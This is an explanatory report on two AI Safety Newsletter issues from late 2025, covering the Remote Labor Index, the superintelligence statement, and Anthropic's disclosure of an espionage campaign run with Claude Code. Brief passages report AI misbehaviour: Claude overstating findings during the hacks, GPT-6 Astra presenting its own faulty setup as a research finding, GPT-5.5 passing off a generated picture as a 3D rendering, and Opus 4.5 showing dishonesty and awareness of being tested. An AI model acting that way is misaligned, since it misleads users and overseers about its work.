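# The AI Safety Newsletter in November 2025: the Remote Labor Index, new frontier models, a cyber-espionage campaign and the push to preempt state AI laws

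## The newsletter and its two issues around November 2025

The *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) is a free digest of news about artificial intelligence and its risks. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is a San Francisco non-profit that does research on AI risk, supports other researchers in the field and advocates for policy. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded and leads it. CAIS became widely known through its May 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

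Every issue opens with the statement "No technical background required". Two or three stories of a few hundred words each follow, then a list of one-line items under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society. The Center for AI Safety publishes the text on Substack and offers an audio version. It also posted AISN 66 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write.

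### Dates and contents

AISN 65 came out on October 29, 2025 and AISN 66 on December 2. The newsletter's feed shows no issue between them, so none is dated November, but AISN 66 is in substance the November issue. It is timestamped 01:35 GMT, when it was still the evening of December 1 in San Francisco. The two issues were nearly five weeks apart, while AISN 64 had come out on October 16, only 13 days before AISN 65. A change of staff may explain the delay, since CAIS was advertising for a writer in AISN 64, and the byline went from the organization's name alone in AISN 65 to Nick Stockton's in AISN 66.

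The table gives rough word counts for the main stories, without headlines, and for the one short item that matters most here.

| Issue | Story | Words | CAIS's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISN 65 | Remote Labor Index | 190 | Built it with Scale AI |
| AISN 65 | Superintelligence statement | 330 | None named |
| AISN 66 | AI Dashboard | 400 | Built it and ran the tests |
| AISN 66 | Push to preempt state AI laws | 360 | None named |
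| AISN 66 | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | Supplied the rankings |
| AISN 66 | Anthropic's espionage disclosure | 19 | None named |

AISN 65 led with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that scores AI agents on paid freelance projects. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a desktop, while a plain chatbot only returns an answer. The issue's second story, on a call to prohibit superintelligence, was longer.

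The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *AI Safety Newsletter #66* opened with the AI Dashboard, a CAIS web page that ranks frontier models by capability and by safety. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the subjects of the issue's third story, were frontier models in November 2025 but no longer are. The second story covered two efforts in Washington to have federal law displace state law, which is called preemption. One was a leaked draft executive order, and the other was a plan to use the annual defense bill.

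The newsletter gave only one sentence to Anthropic's report that attackers had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign. It is the third of five items under Civil Society, between a paper on the safety of open-source models and a startup's announcement of a model for scientific research.

The short items are worth reading in order because they can follow a story from one issue to the next. AISN 65 briefly mentions Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. By AISN 66, a pro-AI political fund called Leading the Future had announced a campaign against him, and the following issue noted its first attack ad.

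### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The statement is one sentence long, and its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and notes that leading companies aim to build it within the next decade. It lists the fears this raises, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

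In its launch announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute praised AI tools as a possible source of human flourishing but criticized companies that pursue something more dangerous without guardrails or public consent.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatures on the day of the launch. The Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 by that evening, and a week later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported over 50,000 in AISN 65. The range of signatories drew as much notice as their number. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Susan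 Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. CAIS called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

FLI released a poll at the same time. According to CAIS's summary in AISN 65, the poll found that about two in three US adults think superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, reported that 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo, which leaves almost a third of respondents who took neither position. FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark later told an audience that 95% of Americans did not want to race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%, even the undecided.

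CAIS also concluded in AISN 65 that opinions on AI risk are changing, and cited the signatures and the poll as proof. The claim may well be true, but the issue gives no evidence for it. The poll shows only where opinion stood in October 2025, with no earlier poll for comparison, and the long list of signatories shows only how broad the support was.

The statement had two predecessors. In a March 2023 letter, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The CAIS sentence of May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contained no policy proposal. Mowshowitz places the new statement between the two because it proposes a ban but would not stop work on ordinary AI systems. He thinks the pause letter did lasting damage, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries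 about advanced AI.

Dean Ball objected to the statement on X the day it launched. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. CAIS covered his complaint only briefly, saying he objected that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium and that doing so would be hard. According to thezvi, Ball also argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". It would need worldwide coordination to keep somebody from building superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination would create a global body with nearly unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

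Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered that a vague statement of values is useful because it creates common knowledge, meaning that people who care about something learn how many others care too, and that specific plans can come afterwards. He also questioned Ball's picture of how a ban would work, and asked why even that version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball replied that he would have kept quiet if the text had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about safety worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he took that condition for a concession to people like Ball.

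Ball made his case at length in November, in a debate with Tegmark that Shapira hosted and transcribed as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want. His example was a system that has largely solved mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not expect it to pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He also argued that speculation cannot establish whether a superintelligence is safe, so someone must build at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. Under a ban, he said, only a specially licensed group could do that, which would create a monopoly, perhaps a cartel of governments, and he considered that dangerous too.

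Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Governments could set safety standards, as they do for medicines, and leave companies to convince independent experts that a system meets them. After thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, caused severe birth defects, regulators asked for trials that measure every side effect instead of writing a rule against that one defect. He added that a company must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a nuclear reactor.

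This answers the problem of definition but raises other problems. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime rather than a ban. The comparison with medicines also shifts the restriction from development to sale. Drug companies make and test a drug before they seek approval, but the statement would prohibit development itself. The comparison with a reactor is closer to what the signatories asked for. But engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from a reactor's design, while Tegmark himself said that most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something so much smarter than people. Ball had therefore found a real gap in the first of the two conditions, because the consensus it demands depends partly on evidence that the prohibition would make hard to gather.

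Ball's argument for the alternative was weaker. He preferred liability, the right to sue a developer whose product does harm, but conceded in the same debate that it fails for the worst cases. Damages from a pandemic would bankrupt any company long before they compensated the victims, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. He accepted that these kinds of risks can justify public policy beyond lawsuits, but feared that a regulator for such a general technology would not stop at catastrophes, and that industries threatened by AI would use it to block competition. That is a reason to design a regulator carefully, but it does not refute Alexander's point that a public demand can reasonably come before the design.

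The number of signatures has kept rising, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives differing totals. A July 2026 snapshot of the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. FLI also joined trade unions, religious organizations and campaign groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a document about keeping humans in charge of AI. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. FLI's Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Ball had asked FLI for something similar a year earlier.

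### CAIS reporting on CAIS

Both issues opened with something CAIS had made, which the organization disclosed by putting its name in both headlines. Still, the newsletter covered this work differently from other people's. The brief item on the FLI statement names a critic and a defender. The items on the Remote Labor Index and the AI Dashboard quote no outsider and mention no weaknesses, and the description of the index as "the first benchmark of its kind" comes from one of its two makers.

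The overlap extends beyond the headlines. In AISN 66, CAIS ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on its own dashboard and called these evaluations independent. They were independent of Google and Anthropic, which matters most when a company praises its own model, but not of the newsletter. The dashboard tracks progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the full range of abilities, using a definition that CAIS published in October. Hendrycks and Tegmark both helped write that definition, so CAIS also had ties to the subject of the FLI story. AISN 66 opened with an appeal for donations, directly above the dashboard announcement.

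CAIS's involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong. It ran the tests and knows what it measured, and readers get the results early and in plain language. But the newsletter doesn't give them a sense of how the measurements might mislead, such as whether the tasks are typical, how much the choice of tests affects a ranking, or what a rival group found. Readers have to go to the technical papers and to people with no stake in them for that. The newsletter has continued to cover projects CAIS is involved in. AISN 74 covered a CAIS paper on how adversaries might turn AI systems against their owners, and AISN 83 featured Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown whose signatures CAIS had promised to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

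### The newsletter since then

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now publishes its *AI Safety Newsletter* more often. Issues appeared about every three weeks between AISN 66 and AISN 74, which came out on June 3, 2026, and have appeared every second Tuesday since late July. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks share the byline with CAIS, and Alice Blair joined them for two of the summer issues. AISN 86, dated November 24, 2026, led with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as the company went public.

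## The Remote Labor Index: how much paid freelance work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects. CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, use it to measure how often an AI agent delivers work that a paying client would accept. The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The makers left out many kinds of job, so neither number is a share of all freelance work. They have also changed the test conditions since the launch.

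### What the index contains

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They picked the categories that suited a standardized test, hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. That gave them 550 projects, which they cut to 240 in 23 categories. Most came from Upwork freelancers, but about 40 did not. The team found 33 online and got permission from their creators, and obtained a handful of others by hiring people for work outside Upwork's categories.

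Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the deliverable a professional produced. One project involves making five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, another involves creating furniture layouts and bathroom designs for an apartment, and a third involves building a browser game about merging falling objects. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. The median price was $200, and the whole set was worth $143,991. CAIS and Scale AI published ten projects and keep the other 230 private so developers cannot train models on them.

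The team excluded physical work, teamwork, anything that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. It also excluded products that a web-based viewer can't display, such as desktop software. Many of these jobs would be hard for an agent. But Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have added little information. Excluding them makes sense for a test meant to track progress over several years, but it lowered the starting score.

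### How people judge the work

An agent receives the brief and the files, works without asking questions and hands in its result. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version as a "reasonable client" would. They give a 1 if such a client would reject the work, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's and a 3 if it is better. Three people judge each submission and the majority decides. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

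The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every submission failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of submissions at random would agree about as often. The team's own checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every submission that the judges had passed, so false successes are unlikely. It also rechecked a random submission from each of 50 projects and found no wrongly failed work, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence, though that limit is more than twice the best agent's score.

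The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. This rate doesn't reflect improvement in work that still fails, so the team also calculates an Elo score, a rating system used in chess. Judges see the work of two agents side by side and choose the one closer to completing the project, or the better one if both complete it. Human professionals are set at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. "Dollars earned" is the total the professionals charged for the projects an agent completed.

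The fourth measure, autoflation, is the fall in the price of the whole bundle when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human prices)

An agent's cost counts as infinite for any project it fails, so the human price applies unless some agent succeeds for less. Three invented projects illustrate this.

| Project | Human price | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest acceptable cost |
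|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | Succeeds for $4 | Fails | $4 |
| Floor plan | $300 | Fails | Succeeds for $16 | $16 |
| Animation | $600 | Fails | Fails | $600 |

The bundle costs $1,000 with professionals alone and $620 with the best mix, so autoflation is 1 − 620/1,000, or 38%. Agents A and B each have an automation rate of one in three, but A earns $100 and B earns $300. The formula somewhat overstates the savings from AI because it omits the cost of failed attempts and of the hours a client spends checking which deliverables are good.

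### The first results

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which the third column shows.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Elo | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
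| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

The results show clearly that every agent failed almost every project, but they are weak evidence for ranking the agents. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, six successes give a 95% interval of about 1% to 5% for the success rate, and even the gap between first and last place could easily be chance. The Elo comparisons are more informative because they also include failed work. They also put Manus first, but they move ChatGPT agent from fifth to third.

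Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. In another, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualizations. Manus, for example, produced acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food company.

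### Whether it was the first of its kind

AISN 65 called the RLI the first benchmark of its kind, which is true only if the kind is defined narrowly. Mazeika and colleagues cite SWE-Lancer, a February 2025 benchmark that tested whether language models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. They also cite OpenAI's GDPval, which came out shortly before the RLI, as the work most similar to theirs. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. The RLI added the combination of whole projects, many different trades and, in most cases, work that clients had paid for.

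Models of the same generation scored very differently on GDPval and the RLI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), put the best scores in February 2026 at 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. It explained the gap by the length and type of the work. RLI projects took people about four times as long on average and mostly call for images, video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval tasks call for text and office documents, which models handle better. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributed the gap to GDPval's tasks being self-contained and needing little background knowledge, which is a weaker explanation because RLI projects are self-contained too.

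Models may also score high on GDPval partly because they have trained on its public tasks. Mercor, a company with a competing benchmark, tested models on an extended version of GDPval with tasks it keeps private. Five leading models scored 79% to 86% on the original public tasks but only 58% to 65% on Mercor's version. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but training on the public tasks would also produce such a gap.

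### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows the main scores. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, so the intervals in the last column were calculated by again treating the 240 projects as a random sample.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 2–7% |
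| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 35–48% |

Fable 5's first reported success rate was 16.1%, which The Decoder cited in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. CAIS pointed out that the rate would still be 14.6% if the model had failed all of the remaining 22. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes in all 240 projects.

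Anthropic published the latest score itself, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, the highest score known in early December 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs runs the human judging for the index, and most of the projects are private, so its evaluators probably judged these runs too.

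Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, a working environment and instructions. In October 2025 GPT-5 completed four projects with a command-line scaffold and two with a scaffold that let it operate a desktop. Desktop sessions ended after an hour by default. Agents could spend up to $30 on a project, but the average submission cost $2.34.

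By July 2026 the setup was far more generous, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. Agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran in those companies' coding tools. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

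Running an old model under the new conditions would best separate the two causes, but Scale Labs' July leaderboard lists no such test. Indirect evidence suggests that better models probably account for most of the increase up to July. CAIS and Scale AI told Brand and Burnham that they had already installed more software and greatly extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%, so those changes were not enough. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then ran in the same July setup, except for the budget, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Nobody has measured how much the critic contributed. The larger budgets also matter for the economics, because a $150 limit is not far below the $200 median price of the human work.

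CAIS also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It tuned the automated judge on four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3% from human judges, then applied it to two new ones. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models almost correctly but overstated the new models' pass rates by a factor of two to three. CAIS blames the judge's poor command of professional software. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model, which a judge would notice only by opening the model. The critic may have added to the overstatement, since it let the new models revise their work until it looked right to an AI.

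In the July results, success on the RLI did not fall as the human time needed for a project rose, and if anything it rose slightly. This goes against the common practice of describing progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. The Center for AI Safety notes that models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Each model had between 15 and 38 successes, so the exact relationship between project length and success is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that the kind of output, more than the length of the projects, kept RLI scores so far below GDPval's.

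### Epoch AI's objections

Brand and Burnham consider the RLI useful but think its name suggests more than it measures. Their main objection is that an agent gets one complete brief and returns one set of files. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and give feedback, and employees have to find the relevant information among many files and systems. So even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over whole occupations. Workers would delegate more and spend more time checking the results. Mazeika and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that an agent scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that a complete brief is more realistic for freelance work than for an office job.

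They also object that the index leans toward multimedia because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues had defended this mix by arguing that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, while Upwork's categories are much more varied. The objection still stands, because their comparison counts categories, and they acknowledge that a count of actual jobs would include more software.

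Critics of the scaffolds said the first tests understated what models could do. The time limit was short, the desktop could not run standard programs such as Photoshop, and the command-line agents relied on a separate video generator that garbled text. CAIS and Scale AI responded with the upgrades already described, but a Linux desktop still cannot run some of the software professionals use.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks such as designing a graphic and planning research, using the standards they apply to colleagues. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task still needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models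 it was testing.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a similar outcome for the next round in November 2026. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3% of the RLI. Epoch's staff may be stricter than a reasonable client, and they used few tasks. But their tasks require a model to gather context and use judgment, which Brand and Burnham had found missing from the RLI.

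### The real freelance market

AI was already changing the freelance market while agents still failed nearly every RLI project. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts each freelancer wins, and measured how much the prediction depends on price and on signs of skill, such as education and client ratings. Then they compared how the role of each changed after the release of ChatGPT in lines of work more and less exposed to AI.

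The importance of skill signals fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Clients also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly treat freelancers in these fields as interchangeable. Demand in exposed categories fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). The true fall may be larger, because the data omit anyone who had closed their account by March 2026. Most of the profile information also comes from that month, so it only approximates what clients saw in earlier years.

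Raw counts of job postings fell much more. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the data firm Vollna found declines in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Entry-level postings fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market shrank by 19.1%, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, and at least half of the RLI's projects fall in that range. But the index leaves out most writing, and it doesn't measure the work lost when a client drafts a product description with ChatGPT instead of posting a job, which can happen long before an agent passes the RLI's test.

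Other work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for comparable postings and that hourly contracts ran about 41% longer. But posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, as MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) points out, so freelancers who win these projects get more work at roughly the same rate. The figures are correlations from two companies that benefit if AI creates demand for freelancers, and they cannot show whether the new projects make up for the small jobs that have been lost.

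## The espionage campaign, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

On November 13, 2025, two weeks after the first Remote Labor Index results, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Within the next eleven days, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which CAIS soon ranked as the safest frontier model.

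### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the accounts involved, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

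Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic said people made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. People had directed the work much more closely in an operation Anthropic reported that summer.

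Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace and pattern of activity, but did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3% to 5% of the work in these examples, well below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20%. But that estimate leaves out the preparation, which would reduce the AI's share if it were counted. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework around Claude, and that people did it.

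Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings", but mentioned only occasional errors in the public summary.

A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary, which had said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The attack actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person, but conventional hacking tools are fast too, so speed alone does not show how much Claude decided for itself.

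In AISN 66, the Center for AI Safety attributed the operations to "cybercriminals" and left out the Chinese state. Anthropic had used "cybercriminals" only in a general remark about people who try to misuse its models. Readers of the newsletter would have pictured theft for profit, but the case mattered in Washington because Anthropic had accused a foreign government's hackers of spying.

### What security researchers doubted

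Much of the criticism concerned information Anthropic had withheld. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations recognize the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray explained that without such traces, defenders cannot tell whether the same campaign hit them. He pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage.

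Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. That helps only those partners, and outsiders still can't check Anthropic's account.

Others questioned how new or autonomous the operation was. Researcher Daniel Card dismissed the disclosure as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the operation but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were.

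Anthropic later conceded part of this. Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. His preliminary estimate was that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly said that the attack was not fully automated but showed that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI. This seems the best reading of the evidence. An intelligence agency short of skilled hackers gains a lot from handing work to AI, even if every technique is old. But the estimate of how much work Claude did rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own logs.

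The attribution is harder to judge. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it but did not explain why in its report. Klein and Graham later cited technical infrastructure, behavior that resembled earlier Chinese operations, and targets that Chinese intelligence would want. The operators also kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese holidays. A work schedule is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. The infrastructure could be much stronger, but Klein said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

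Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker watches for misuse. She suggested that they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. Graham thought they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. He also testified that the group tried hard to hide, which doesn't fit well with Saade's theory.

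### Beijing and Congress respond

China rejected the accusation the next day. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking. He did not dispute any detail of the operation, but he had little to dispute because Anthropic had not published the evidence behind its attribution.

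On November 26 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The Republican chairmen who signed the letter wrote that the case showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercial American AI, even when the provider has strong safeguards and reacts quickly. They also mentioned Claude's fabrications. The headline of their announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), cautiously called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

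Members were less careful at the December 17 hearing, where Graham spoke for Anthropic. In the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Josh Brecheen, a Republican chairman, said that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of the companies may be American, but Anthropic had not identified any.

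Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, used the case to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham agreed that the United States should keep its lead in computing power. The campaign supports the case for restricting chip sales only indirectly, since the hackers used an American model on American infrastructure and chip controls would not have stopped them. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, connected the two by arguing that if China trains equally capable models, American companies will have no control over their safeguards.

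Graham asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing information about attacks, and more AI tools for defenders. Magaziner pressed him on why detection took about two weeks after the first confirmed attack, and asked the witnesses whether the country needed minimum standards for safeguards. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered by describing a framework and an industry coalition that Google supports, neither of which is a legal requirement.

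### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. The Center for AI Safety reported in AISN 66 that Anthropic's safety audit found Opus 4.5 measurably safer than earlier models but still vulnerable to some jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. The audit also found that the model showed some dishonesty and tended to notice when it was being tested. This makes the good results less reassuring, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

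Google acknowledged risks in some of Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities, such as cybersecurity, and said it had added protections under its Frontier Safety framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Google also found in internal tests that the model could manipulate users. The company had not yet fully released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version with enhanced reasoning, because safety testing was still under way.

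Developers choose their own tests for such documents, which makes models from different companies hard to compare. CAIS gives every model on its AI Dashboard the same tests. The dashboard's text index averages five tests, covering coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text adventure games. Its vision index uses five others, covering embodied reasoning (the kind a robot needs to act in a physical scene), navigation, mental visualization, intuitive physics and puzzles. The dashboard also tracks progress toward full self-driving, using a volunteer project's records of when drivers had to take over from Tesla's software.

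Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability indexes and Opus 4.5 came second. On some tests Gemini 3 Pro beat models only weeks older by ten points or more. Opus 4.5 was ahead by 0.2 points on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, or by one task if CAIS used the common 500-task version. Gemini 3 Pro did not lead on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, of which it completed 1.25%.

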